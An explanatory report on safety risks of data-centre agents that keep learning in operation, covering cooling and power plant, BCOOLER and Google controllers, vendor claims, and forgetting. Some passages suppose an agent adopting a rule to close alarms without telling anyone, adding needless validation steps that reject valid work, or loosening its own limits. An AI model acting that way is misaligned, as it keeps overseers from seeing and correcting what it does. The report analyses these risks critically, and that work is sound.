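# Autonomous agents that keep learning while they run data centres: risks, limits and assurance

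## Data-centre agents and the ways they keep learning

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Operators have automated that equipment for decades, mostly with fixed rules such as "if the water is too warm, open the valve further". More recently, some have handed part of the work to software agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation, act on it and record the result, for months, without a person starting each round. Google's cooling controllers are the best-known early case. Some agents stay as their developers shipped them, but others change while they run, by retraining on data from the plant or by writing notes and procedures that they later reuse. An operator who tested such an agent in January is running a somewhat different one in June, and most of the safety questions about these systems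 come from that difference.

### The building and its networks

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and data centres built for AI increasingly use liquid instead of air to remove it. *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers*, from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI hardware, describes a design in which liquid flows through plates that sit directly on the chip packages. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, the warm liquid then travels round the technology cooling loop to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger passes the heat into a second circuit, the facility loop. The facility loop releases the heat outdoors, with help from chillers (large refrigeration machines) when the weather is too warm. The coolant supply temperature gets a lot of commercial attention because chillers use a lot of power, and they have to run less if the liquid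 can safely be warmer when it reaches the racks.

A person or a program has to choose that temperature, which engineers call the setpoint. A simple local control loop then holds the temperature there by moving valves and changing pump speeds. The standard loop is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which corrects according to how large the present error is, how much error has built up, and how fast the error is changing. It does not learn, but it is cheap and well understood, and it can keep holding the last setpoint if the more advanced software above it stops.

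Power passes from the utility through transformers and switchgear, then an uninterruptible power supply, then distribution units that feed each rack. If the utility's supply fails, batteries in the uninterruptible power supply can carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Chillers often have generator backup but no batteries, so a brief power failure that never reaches the servers can still interrupt their cooling, and dense racks heat up fast.

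The systems that run this equipment form layers. The bottom layer consists of field devices such as sensors, valves, pumps and circuit breakers. Local controllers in the next layer run the PID loops. The building management system (BMS) is above them, and staff use it to see readings and alarms and to enter setpoints, usually alongside a similar system for electrical power. The top layer is the business network, which has email, ticketing and a route to the internet. A well-designed site puts a guarded buffer zone between the business network and the layers below.

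Those lower layers are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The machines that process data are information technology (IT). NVIDIA (2026) notes in a post on liquid-cooled sites that different teams have historically run the two. This division has become awkward. When coolant leaks, for example, the IT team has to stop the workloads on the affected servers and the OT team has to shut valves and power circuits. Software that coordinates IT and OT needs a connection between them, and so does an agent that uses data from one to control equipment in the other.

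### A plant controller, an operations agent and an example site

The agents at work in this setting come in two kinds, which have little in common beyond the word.

A plant controller is a learned program that chooses settings for cooling or power equipment every few seconds or minutes. Typically, it reads the rack power, the coolant temperatures and the weather, then picks a supply setpoint that keeps the chips within their limits and the chillers mostly idle. In *LC-Opt*, a benchmark built on a simulation of the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, learned controllers set the supply temperature, the flow rate and individual valves at the cabinets. The simulation covers the system from the cooling towers down to groups of server blades.

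An operations agent is built around a language model and diagnoses faults and changes software, workloads or configuration through tools, which are functions the model can call. In a typical job, a training run has slowed down, and the agent searches the logs, finds a network link that keeps dropping, moves the run to other servers and opens a repair ticket. Phaidra, a Seattle company whose products cover both kinds of work, says it uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and language models for separate tasks, such as managing coolant distribution units and analysing large amounts of sensor data.

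As an example, a fictional site has ten data halls, and all its numbers are illustrative. Each hall has its own plant controller, which chooses a coolant supply setpoint every five minutes and must keep the supply at or below 27 °C. One operations agent serves the whole site. The 27 °C limit is not a recommendation, and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* advertises liquid cooling at 45 °C for its newest hardware. The five-minute interval is closer to some current practice. Sacra, an investment-research firm and not a very strong source on engineering, reports that Phaidra adjusts valves, pumps and fans every five to ten minutes.

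Even at one decision every five minutes, each hall's controller makes 288 decisions a day. Ten halls make 2,880 a day, or slightly over a million a year. Staff can't approve a million setpoints a year, so human approval has to apply to something less frequent, either bounds that people set in advance or changes to the controllers themselves. If every controller retrained once a day, an engineer could at least look at the ten resulting changes.

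The operations agent makes far fewer decisions, but when it stores a lesson after a fault in hall 2, it can use that lesson in hall 9 the same afternoon.

### Where an agent can keep what it has learned

Whatever an agent carries from one task to the next is its persistent state, and an update is any change to that state that can alter later behaviour. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, sort this state into four stores and write the agent as

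A = (Θ, M, T, W)

Θ (theta) stands for the weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output. M is memory, which holds notes, summaries of past incidents and facts about the site. T covers tools and skills, including any scripts the agent has written for itself. W is the workflow, the rules for which steps happen in which order, who must approve them, when to retry them and which agent gets which job.

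An agent can store the same lesson in M, T, W or Θ, with different consequences. Suppose a temperature sensor in hall 7 reads two degrees too high (again, illustrative). In M, the lesson is a sentence that the agent may look up and weigh against other evidence. In T, it is a function that subtracts two degrees from every reading in hall 7. In W, it might become a rule to close mild high-temperature alarms from hall 7 without telling anyone. In Θ, it is a tendency, spread over many weights, to run hall 7 a little warmer than its readings would suggest.

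Once a technician replaces the sensor, the note, the function, the rule and the weights are all wrong. The note is easy to find, but somebody has to remember that the function and the rule exist. Nobody can find the error by reading the weights, and the remedy is to train the model further or go back to an older version.

Chen and colleagues distinguish memories, which record what happened, from skills, which specify how to act. They argue that permission to store information does not settle what it may influence later. They also include information stored outside the agent, such as in tickets, shared documents and code repositories. If the operations agent writes "hall 7 sensor reads high" in a maintenance ticket, a later agent or a new employee may take it as settled fact, and the ticket will remain even if the agent's own memory is deleted.

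The notation in this scheme also works for cooling plants, but most of the evidence behind it does not carry over. The survey covers agents built on language models, and describes memory as the store with the strongest evidence and model weights as a much less mature area. This literature fits an operations agent well, because its language model often comes from an outside supplier and its learning goes mainly into M, T and W, but a plant controller keeps most of what it has learned in Θ.

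### One cycle, from observation to commit

Chen and colleagues describe learning as a loop. For example, if a training run in hall 6 keeps crashing, the operations agent first observes by reading the job's logs and the network counters. It then acts by taking one suspect server out of service and restarting the run. An hour without a crash provides feedback, but the agent itself has not changed yet.

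Next it proposes updates. From this one episode it might draw several candidates:

- a memory entry saying that this server dropped its network link, and that removing it stopped the crashes;
- a skill, in the form of a script that takes any server with a dropped link out of service;
- a workflow rule that runs the script after every crash of this type without asking anyone.

The agent selects a candidate or decides to keep nothing, and finally commits the choice by writing it to the store where later tasks will find it. In the survey's version of the loop, the final step can also revise, ignore or quarantine the selected update.

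The selection step in this model has two inputs: an estimate of how useful the update is, and a condition that the evidence and permissions it needs are in place. The hall 6 example shows why these must be kept separate. All the candidates would score about equally well on usefulness, since any of them would have fixed the crash that prompted them. But one quiet hour is decent evidence for the memory entry, thin evidence for the script and almost none for the rule. Chen and colleagues argue that local success shows that an update was useful but does not authorise its wider reuse.

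A plant controller follows the same loop in principle, but the steps are harder to see in practice. The controller reads temperatures and loads, sets the supply temperature to 25 °C, and five minutes later receives feedback on the energy used and the temperatures reached. The proposed update is a small change to a great many weights, which engineers can judge only by testing how the changed controller behaves. In some designs, the training program computes the change and applies it to the running controller in one operation, so proposing, selecting and committing happen together, with no opportunity to test the change first.

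### When the learning takes effect, and two meanings of "unsupervised"

How much room there is for a test depends on the arrangement. With a frozen model, the weights (Θ) never change after installation, but the agent can still rewrite its memory, scripts and workflow. A vendor's statement that "the model is frozen" therefore covers only Θ, not the other three stores.

Scheduled retraining changes the weights at known times. The operator gathers data for a day or a month, trains a new version away from the plant and then swaps it in. Each version is a separate, dated file, and the operator has time to test the new one before the swap and keep the old one. Continuous updating changes the weights slightly as each batch of data arrives, with no pause for testing. Unless the operator saves copies, there is no earlier version to go back to.

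Memory that an agent writes while working takes effect even faster. An entry can influence the agent's behaviour the next time the agent retrieves it, which may be minutes later and in a different hall. People overlook this kind of learning most easily because it happens without anyone training a model.

The word "unsupervised" causes confusion here. In machine learning it is a technical term for learning from data without labels, for instance when a program sorts alarms into groups that nobody defined beforehand. In ordinary speech it means that nobody is watching. The two are independent. A program that groups unlabelled alarms, with an engineer approving every new grouping before it takes effect, is unsupervised only in the technical sense. A cooling model that retrains every night on carefully labelled data and goes live with no check is a case of supervised learning in the textbook and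 an unsupervised system to anyone standing in the plant. (Reinforcement learning, the method behind many plant controllers, counts as neither in the textbook, since it works from rewards.)

The ordinary sense is the one that matters for safety, and "unreviewed learning" is a clearer name for it. It means learning whose updates take effect without approval from a person or an independent test. An automated test counts as review if it is independent of the agent, so a system's learning can be reviewed without any human involvement.

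### What vendors say is running in late 2026

By February 2025 the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, had defined agentic AI for the industry to include learning from live data. In the report that set out the definition, *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk*, O'Brien (2025) judged that many of the benefits remained theoretical. Vendors now describe systems in production, but nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that sell or use them. The systems also differ widely in what they are allowed to do.

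In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only gives advice and human operators take any action. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that the operator Aligned Data Centers is deploying Phaidra's Prism across its sites as a "read-only intelligence layer". Prism takes in documentation and readings from building management and electrical monitoring systems, looks for early irregularities and answers questions in plain language. According to Phaidra, Prism maps how each facility's systems depend on one another, and at one customer it detected early signs of chiller trouble that led staff to more than 50 malfunctioning fans.

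Prism has only read access to the plant, but its own persistent state may still change. Its map is a form of memory (Phaidra calls it a "living operational model"), and an error in the map could affect the equipment if an operator followed advice based on it.

NVIDIA (2026) runs what it calls an AI Factory Operations Agent on its own production clusters ("AI factory" is its term for a data centre built for AI). A central agent passes engineers' questions to specialised agents for areas such as hardware, job recovery and cluster management. These agents look for the causes of problems across computing, network and scheduling, and they reach the infrastructure only through sets of approved tools. It is not entirely clear how much the agents are allowed to change. A machine-written summary at the top of NVIDIA's post lists "read-only investigation" among the practices that built trust, but the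 description of the architecture diagram includes agents that run commands to resolve issues. Both may be right, for different agents or at different stages. NVIDIA's outline of the architecture mentions no step that carries lessons from one investigation to the next.

Leak-response software controls more physical equipment and, as far as NVIDIA describes it, does not learn. NVIDIA's Mission Control software links cluster management to the BMS, so that a leak alarm can trigger it to stop workloads, isolate servers, and adjust power circuits and cooling valves. It follows policies that the operator configures in advance, with templates for anything from a single device to a whole building. CoreWeave says that Valvey, its coolant management system, similarly isolates racks and performs emergency shutdowns "without manual intervention". Such software can do a great deal of damage if someone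 configures it badly, but its behaviour does not change over time, so ordinary testing suits it.

Phaidra offers an agent that learns and controls CDUs directly. According to Phaidra (2026), when a large AI job starts, thousands of chips go from idle to full power within seconds, but a PID loop reacts only once the coolant has warmed, three to five minutes later. Operators therefore overcool all the time to leave a margin. Phaidra says its agent instead monitors rack power, which rises before the temperature does, and sends new setpoints straight to the CDU in under ten seconds.

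Phaidra reports that its agent cut temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control in live tests on an NVIDIA cluster and on CoreWeave's hardware. It says that it and CoreWeave are now extending the agent through CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. The partners who ran these tests all have a stake in the result. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, covered the announcement but added no independent measurements. CoreWeave confirms on its liquid cooling page that it uses AI agents to manage heat, but does not mention Phaidra or learning there.

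Phaidra calls this agent "self-learning" and claims that it learns both in simulation, before installation, and while it controls real equipment. In Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX blueprint* (2025), the agent first trains on a digital copy of an NVIDIA cluster. A graph compares the old control system, the agent after simulation training, and the agent after "several hours of live learning on the production system", when it had improved again.

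Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) makes the same claim about a 100 MW cluster at an unnamed site, where the agent kept learning with "No human intervention". The piece is promotional, written in the voice of an unnamed engineer, and its numbers are imprecise. It reports an 80% reduction in thermal spikes, but also a fall in overshoot from 3–5 °C to under 0.5 °C, which would be a reduction of at least 83%. The engineer also says that "the safety system was learning in real time". This is probably loose writing, since Sacra describes Phaidra's product as having built-in guardrails that enforce absolute limits, plus a manual override. If it were literally true, it would be alarming, because a safety system ought to stay as its designers tested it.

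According to Phaidra, updating in production has happened, but it is unclear whether it continues. Several hours of live learning could be a commissioning step, after which the weights stay fixed. On its product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, Phaidra promises that the agent will "continuously adapt" to workloads, hardware drift and site conditions, but this could also describe a controller with fixed weights, which still responds differently when its inputs differ.

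"No human intervention" is also ambiguous. It rules out an engineer tuning the agent by hand, but not an automated test that every new version must pass. Phaidra does not say in these announcements or on its product page how often the weights change at CoreWeave, who or what approves a change, or whether operators can restore an earlier version. On this evidence, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the fleet is learning without review, so a prospective customer would have to ask Phaidra.

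## How a cooling controller that retrains every day works

Phaidra has published little about how its agent learns. There is a much fuller account of BCOOLER, an older controller that Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane Technologies tested on two large cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the algorithm, most of its settings and a long list of problems. Neither plant served a data centre, and the work is four years old. But BCOOLER descends from the controllers that Google built for its own data centres, and it retrained every day on data that included the results of its own decisions.

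### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's first system only recommended changes, and operators decided which to make. Its engineers trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same quantity, on historical records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. According to the engineers' account, quoted by InfoQ (2016), the networks predicted average future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A perfect site would score 1.0. Silicon UK's *Google Uses DeepMind AI To Slash Data Centre Energy Use* reports that networks also predicted temperature and pressure for the next hour.

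*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports a large saving, and press coverage made it larger. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) says overall energy use also fell by 15%. Both figures can be right only if cooling used about 37% of the electricity, which is a lot for sites that Google described as already highly optimised, so the 15% probably refers to something narrower.

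The operators told Google that they had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but that following the advice took too much effort. By 2018 the software was making the changes itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud service that collected a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The service then picked the combination with the lowest predicted consumption among those that satisfied its safety constraints.

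Google described eight safety mechanisms around this loop. The service estimated its confidence in every possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the chosen action against a list of constraints the operators had written, and the local control system checked it against its own list before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would then take over. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

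The improvement over the historical baseline, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Google attributed the increase to more data, which may well be right, but the published graph doesn't establish it. The nine months spanned several seasons, and one of Google's operators praised the way the system exploited winter weather. Gasparik and colleagues mention no correction for weather and no conventional controller running alongside for comparison, so colder weather could account for some unknown part of the increase.

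### What BCOOLER reads, sets and predicts

BCOOLER's plant was harder to run because it had several chillers and demand varied with the number of people in the buildings, whereas demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady. Before BCOOLER was installed, a rule-based program called the sequence of operations determined which machines ran and at what setpoints. BCOOLER sent alternative settings to the building management system, and the ordinary local loops still held the equipment to them.

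Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements, which engineers had selected from 176, and chose 12 settings. These included the water temperature for each chiller (between 40 and 52 °F, or about 4 to 11 °C), the number of cooling towers in use, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of chillers running. The model was poorly suited to learning how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the model forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote fixed rules for that decision and left the rest to the model.

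Each network takes in 62 numbers, the 50 measurements plus the 12 settings under consideration, and produces 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 each concern a reading with a limit, such as the highest temperature the supply water will reach in that time. For every five-minute record in the log, the training program looks up the power and the readings over the following 15 minutes and uses them as the correct answers. The team had no accurate simulator and needed no physical model of the building.

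BCOOLER used scheduled retraining at a very short interval. It retrained daily on all data up to and including the latest day, then used the new networks to choose its actions. Each day added about 300 records, or about 10,000 a month.

The ensemble had ten networks with the same architecture. They started from different random weights and received the records in different orders. Their forecasts are close together when the log holds many similar situations and tend to spread apart in unfamiliar ones. The mean of the ten forecasts is μ and their standard deviation is σ. This makes σ an easily computed estimate of how uncertain the forecast is, though it captures only the differences between networks. If a sensor reads one degree low, all ten networks train on the same wrong numbers, and σ can be tiny while every forecast is wrong.

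### How it picks an action

The program first generates combinations of the 12 settings by brute force. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations. It then discards any that break one of 59 fixed constraints on the actions themselves, such as a minimum chiller temperature, and keeps up to 100,000 candidates. Most are close to the current settings, but a few are larger changes. The networks predict the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each candidate. The whole decision must take no more than a minute.

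Next comes the filter. For a reading with an upper limit u, a candidate survives only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where α sets how much extra margin the controller demands for each unit of uncertainty. Take the fictional site's supply limit of 27 °C and set α to 2 (all illustrative). One candidate has a forecast of 26.4 ± 0.2 °C, which gives 26.4 + 0.4 = 26.8, so it passes. Another has a forecast of 26.2 ± 0.5 °C. Its mean is lower, but 26.2 + 1.0 = 27.2, so the filter removes it. Luo and colleagues themselves used α = 1, and at that setting both candidates would pass:

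| Forecast supply temperature | μ + ασ with α = 1 | μ + ασ with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 ± 0.2 °C | 26.6 °C, passes | 26.8 °C, passes |
| 26.2 ± 0.5 °C | 26.7 °C, passes | 27.2 °C, fails |

So α is a safety setting in its own right, and someone has to choose it.

The controller chooses only among candidates that pass the filter. It usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it experiments by treating uncertainty as a bonus and drawing at random, with the odds favouring candidates that have low predicted energy use and high uncertainty. These experiments supply data that the log would otherwise lack. At one decision every five minutes, each hall would run about 14 experiments a day, and the example site's ten halls would together run about 144.

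The building management system checked each action again and could change it before it reached the equipment. BCOOLER handed control back to the sequence of operations if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or if no candidate action passed the filter. Staff on either side could also switch it off whenever its recommendations worried them. BCOOLER could take control only after an operator had flipped a switch.

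The program never sends an action that breaks a fixed constraint, but it can keep sensor readings within their limits only as far as its forecasts are right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that some small violations were acceptable. That is reasonable for a shopping centre, where people can tolerate being warm for half an hour. A data hall with a hard temperature limit would also need a run-time check that does not depend on the learned forecasts.

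### Whether this is reinforcement learning

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts BCOOLER as a field case of reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case. He wants a public primary source showing that Google used a reinforcement-learning controller rather than predictive control, in which a program uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and takes the best action.

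BCOOLER shows how little can separate reinforcement learning from predictive control. Within any single five-minute step, it does exactly what a predictive controller does. Luo and colleagues call it reinforcement learning because of its daily cycle, in which the controller acts, the networks learn from what followed, and the new networks lead to different actions the next day. They describe the core algorithm as "similar to" the one in Google's data centres, and many of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so they were in a position to know. This is decent evidence against Rawat's doubt, but it is not conclusive, because "similar" leaves open whether Google's version ran deliberate experiments or retrained daily, and the term reinforcement learning never appears in the 2018 announcement.

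For safety, whether a controller learns from the results of its own actions matters more than the label. Google said its system improved with more data, which suggests that it learned this way, but did not say how often.

### The trials against the existing controller

The trials used two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the sequence of operations alternated daily for about three months at each site, so that both ran in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of demand. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group. This design makes the comparison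 much more reliable than one based on the previous year's bills.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat infers from the order in which the sites appear that the 9% was at the university. The engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trials, so an average plant might have saved more. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, because on hot, busy days the machines run near their maximum and any controller has few options.

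BCOOLER kept readings within their safety limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. A few limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team worked with Trane to correct them. Being no worse than the existing controller is a sensible standard for comfort cooling. But two three-month trials with control on alternate days provide little evidence about rare events, and neither trial included the sudden jumps in load that an AI data hall produces.

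The savings grew during the trial that Luo and colleagues plot, as they had at Google. The team offers three possible reasons: more data, software fixes made during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room to optimise. It couldn't separate their effects because it didn't have time to run two versions of BCOOLER against each other for months, for instance one that kept learning and one with frozen weights. The trials therefore support the combination of forecasts, filter and retraining, but don't show what the daily retraining added.

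### Forecasts that ignored the controls

The models in early versions had an acceptable average error but were close to useless for choosing between settings, a fault that ordinary accuracy figures could not reveal. The sequence of operations follows fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in the logs. The models could therefore predict the next day's energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone, and they learned to ignore the settings. When engineers changed a setting in the input, the forecast didn't change.

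The team found the fault with what it called unit tests, a software term for small checks of one behaviour at a time. Each test takes a real moment from the log, changes one setting while holding everything else constant, and compares the predicted change with the change engineers expect. For example, running two chillers uses more power than running one when the building load is around 200 tons (one ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), but less power at 800 tons. A test can start from a moment of low load with two chillers on, switch one off in the input and check whether the energy forecast drops as it should, but in early models the forecast did not change at all.

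The engineers collected a few dozen relationships like this from cooling experts and from careful analysis of the logs. They then generated tests automatically and combined the results into one score, the average of

|predicted change − expected change| / typical size of that change

A lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To repair the fault, the engineers cut the inputs down to those that plausibly mattered for each prediction. They also split the network so that different forecasts, such as those for flow rate and energy, no longer used the same inputs. These changes sometimes made the ordinary error figures worse, but the team accepted that to get a model that responded to its controls.

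This is probably the most useful part of the work for anyone judging a controller that retrains, because it gives an example of an automated test that compares a new model with outside knowledge and can fail it even when its accuracy looks good. Luo and colleagues do not say whether every daily version had to pass the test before it took control, or only redesigned ones. If only redesigned versions did, most of BCOOLER's updates were unreviewed learning in the sense used here. The expected relationships can also go out of date, since some of them came from logs of the plant as it was then.

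### Sensors that jump, limits that clash and data of its own making

At one plant, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F (about 1.1 °C) higher than the master sensor on the shared supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The 45 °F limit applied to the master sensor. BCOOLER learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F at the master sensor. Luo and colleagues list this among BCOOLER's successes, and it was a success in terms of energy.

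Like the correction for hall 7's faulty sensor, though, what the controller learned here becomes wrong once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor. A setting of 47 °F then produces water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. The logs contain a jump of this kind on the day someone calibrated the chiller sensors. Daily retraining will eventually correct the error, but unless the network can detect the change from its other inputs, this will be slow, because each day adds only 300 records to the 10,000 from each earlier month. The master sensor may instead have been the faulty one. In that case, the water had been too warm all along, and the controller had learned to keep the sensor's reading within the limit, but not the water itself.

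The limits also caused problems. Building managers can look at a situation and tell whether something is wrong, but they had never had to write down every rule in mathematical form. They ended up with 59 constraints on actions and 24 on readings, some of which contradicted each other. At times the filter removed every candidate, and BCOOLER had nothing to send. The system failed safely because the sequence of operations took over, but the engineers then had to work out which rules were in conflict. They found other mistakes by noticing that the old controller regularly did things that BCOOLER was not allowed to do, and they and Trane relaxed those constraints. People made these changes knowing the reasons for them, which is very different from letting a controller loosen its own limits whenever they block an action it would otherwise take.

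Even after the redesign, with the old controller's logs in the training data, the models couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, and those pumps use a lot of power. The team therefore limited the daily retraining on "all data" to data from the days when BCOOLER was in control. Settings varied more on those days, though there was about ten times as much data from the old controller.

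This worked, but the controller's choices now determine what the next version can learn, and daily retraining corrects some errors better than others. If the networks wrongly predict that a setting is safe, the controller tries it and logs a temperature that is too high. The next day's training raises the temperature forecast for that setting, but only after the overheating has done its damage. If the networks wrongly predict that a setting is unsafe, the error mostly wastes energy, but retraining doesn't correct it. The filter removes the setting every time, even from the experiments, so no record ever contradicts the forecast.

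### Later trials in working data centres

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to run the air-cooling units in the server rooms of a large commercial data centre. "Offline" means that the controller learns entirely from a fixed log of past operation, with no experiments on live equipment. For a room with 11 cooling units, it reads about 80 values every two to five minutes and sets each unit's fan speed and valve opening. Its reward falls as fan speeds and valve openings increase, and falls steeply when the air in the cold aisles, which the servers draw in for cooling, gets too warm.

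A fixed log omits most of the possible settings because a conventional controller produced it, and the same gap spoiled BCOOLER's early models. Zhan and colleagues address this by building some physics into the model. It represents which sensors are near which cooling units, and training penalises it if its forward and backward predictions of temperature change are inconsistent. They report energy savings of 14 to 21% in the cooling system over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violation of any safety or operational limit. Because such violations are unacceptable at a production site, they compared their method with others on a separate test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

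Phaidra's live tests in 2026 measured temperature overshoot, not energy savings, so the two results can't be compared directly. Phaidra also advertises learning on the production system, which Zhan and colleagues' method does not need.

Trials of either sort remain rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) sorts 28 studies of data-centre control by how they were tested. Eighteen used only simulation or replayed data, two used a physical testbed or field deployment, and three reported results from a production facility. One person did the sorting, from abstracts, and the collection leaves out Zhan and colleagues' trial, so the count of three is too low. Even so, studies that use only simulation or replayed data probably do outnumber physical trials. The studies of learned cooling control reported savings of roughly 7 to 27%. These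 figures are hard to compare with each other or with BCOOLER's, because each depends on how good the previous controller was and which equipment the researchers included.

### Why keep learning at all

An operator still has reason to retrain a controller that can save 14% or more after learning from a fixed log, because the plant changes. Over months and years, minerals, biofilm, dust and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchanger and make it less efficient. When somebody cleans it, its efficiency jumps back. Sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. During BCOOLER's trials, the team also made several changes to the software that passed its actions to the equipment.

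Freezing the weights does not protect a controller from any of this. Suppose a hall's controller learned in January, with clean equipment, that certain settings keep the supply at 26.4 ± 0.2 °C. By August the heat exchanger has fouled and the same settings give 27.1 °C (both figures are illustrative). The forecast still passes the filter, and σ may stay low because the ten networks were all trained on January data and can still agree with one another. Results from a test run in January would be just as misleading. Ullah and colleagues cite a field study of learned control in working buildings in which performance fell as conditions changed, though they do not say whether that controller was still learning.

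So there is a good case for updating the controller, but a weaker one for doing it every day. Fouling builds up over months. Cleaning and recalibration cause sudden changes, but maintenance staff know the dates and could trigger a retraining and a test straight afterwards. Each new day of data also becomes less valuable as records accumulate, adding about 3% to a month of records but less than 0.3% to a year of them. Daily retraining makes most sense in the first weeks, when the controller has seen very little data and, as Luo and colleagues found, the building's managers expect it to match the old system soon. After that, a monthly update that is properly tested before it goes live would probably keep most of the benefit, although nobody has published a side-by-side trial of the two schedules.

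## What goes wrong when nobody reviews what an agent learns

Most updates help with the problem that prompted them. A controller retrains and forecasts last week's weather better, or an operations agent saves a script and clears the next crash in two minutes instead of twenty. Any damage tends to appear elsewhere, in another hall or another season, and the agent often has no data that would reveal it. Since 2025, several research groups have measured such damage in language-model agents by letting them learn from one set of tasks and then testing them on another. There is less direct evidence about plant controllers, but some of the same mechanisms apply to them.

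### Data that the agent has narrowed

A controller that learns mainly from its own choices, as BCOOLER did, can end up with little data on settings it will later need. Suppose the controller in hall 4 finds that 25 °C is the cheapest supply temperature in nearly all weather (the figures are illustrative). After six months, almost all the recent records in its log are from around 25 °C. Then an operator who is about to test the power supply asks for 21 °C, to build up a reserve of cold water. The networks have to forecast the effects of a setting that is rare in their data, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

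An operations agent that always responds to a problem the same way limits what it can learn. If it moves every slow training run to other servers, and the runs usually speed up, its memory fills with successful moves. It has no record of runs that would have recovered on their own, so it can't learn that many of the moves were unnecessary.

Later learning can then build on the mistake. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an inaccurate summary can become the basis for a reusable skill. The skill then appears to work, which seems to confirm the summary. In the example, the agent might write a script that moves every slow run automatically, then count each run that recovers afterwards as further evidence for the script.

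### Forgetting the heatwave

A hall that logs one record every five minutes produces 105,120 records a year. A three-day heatwave accounts for 864 of them, or 0.8%, and a ten-minute run on generator power accounts for two. If the controller retrains on the whole year, errors on those records barely affect the average error that training is meant to reduce. If it retrains only on the latest 60 days, the data no longer includes July's heatwave by October. In both cases, the average forecast can improve while the forecast for a 38 °C afternoon gets worse.

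Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive a formula for a single small update. It assumes that the agent already does as well as it can on the old tasks, so that any small change in its weights leaves the old error the same or makes it worse. One step of training on new tasks then raises the error on the old tasks by about

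½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the training step, g is the gradient of the error on the new tasks (training moves the weights in the opposite direction), and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the error on the old tasks rises in each direction. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. A small change to the weights behind the heatwave forecast may do more harm than a large change to weights that matter only in mild weather. The formula requires quantities that vary smoothly, as weights do, so it is only an analogy for notes, scripts and workflow rules.

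Yu and colleagues tested forgetting in all four stores. In each, they compared an agent that learned without restriction with one that also protected whatever had worked before. The difference was largest in the workflow test, where agents started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and rewrote it after failing on complex ones. When GPT-5.1 did the rewriting, the unrestricted workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and the protected one 52.8%. Both scores were measured after the learning, so the 11-point gap is the benefit of protection, not the amount forgotten. The protected workflow also did better on the complex tasks, scoring 33.4% compared with 23.9%.

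The unrestricted agent had added a validation step after each failure. Each step was a reasonable repair, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual. The differences in the other stores were much smaller, at most 2.6 percentage points for skills and 1.4 for weights, and some may be due to chance.

The agent in the skills test had a fixed-size library, and when the library was full, the agent deleted the skill it had used least often. This rule would be a bad idea in a data centre. Generators seldom start, so an operations agent with this rule would delete its procedure for starting one long before its procedure for restarting a hung job.

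Gong and colleagues rightly caution that forgetting a capability is not in itself a safety failure. An agent that can no longer format the weekly report is only less useful, but a controller that forgets how a hall behaves on generator power could make a mistake that overheats the servers.

### A score that stands in for the aim

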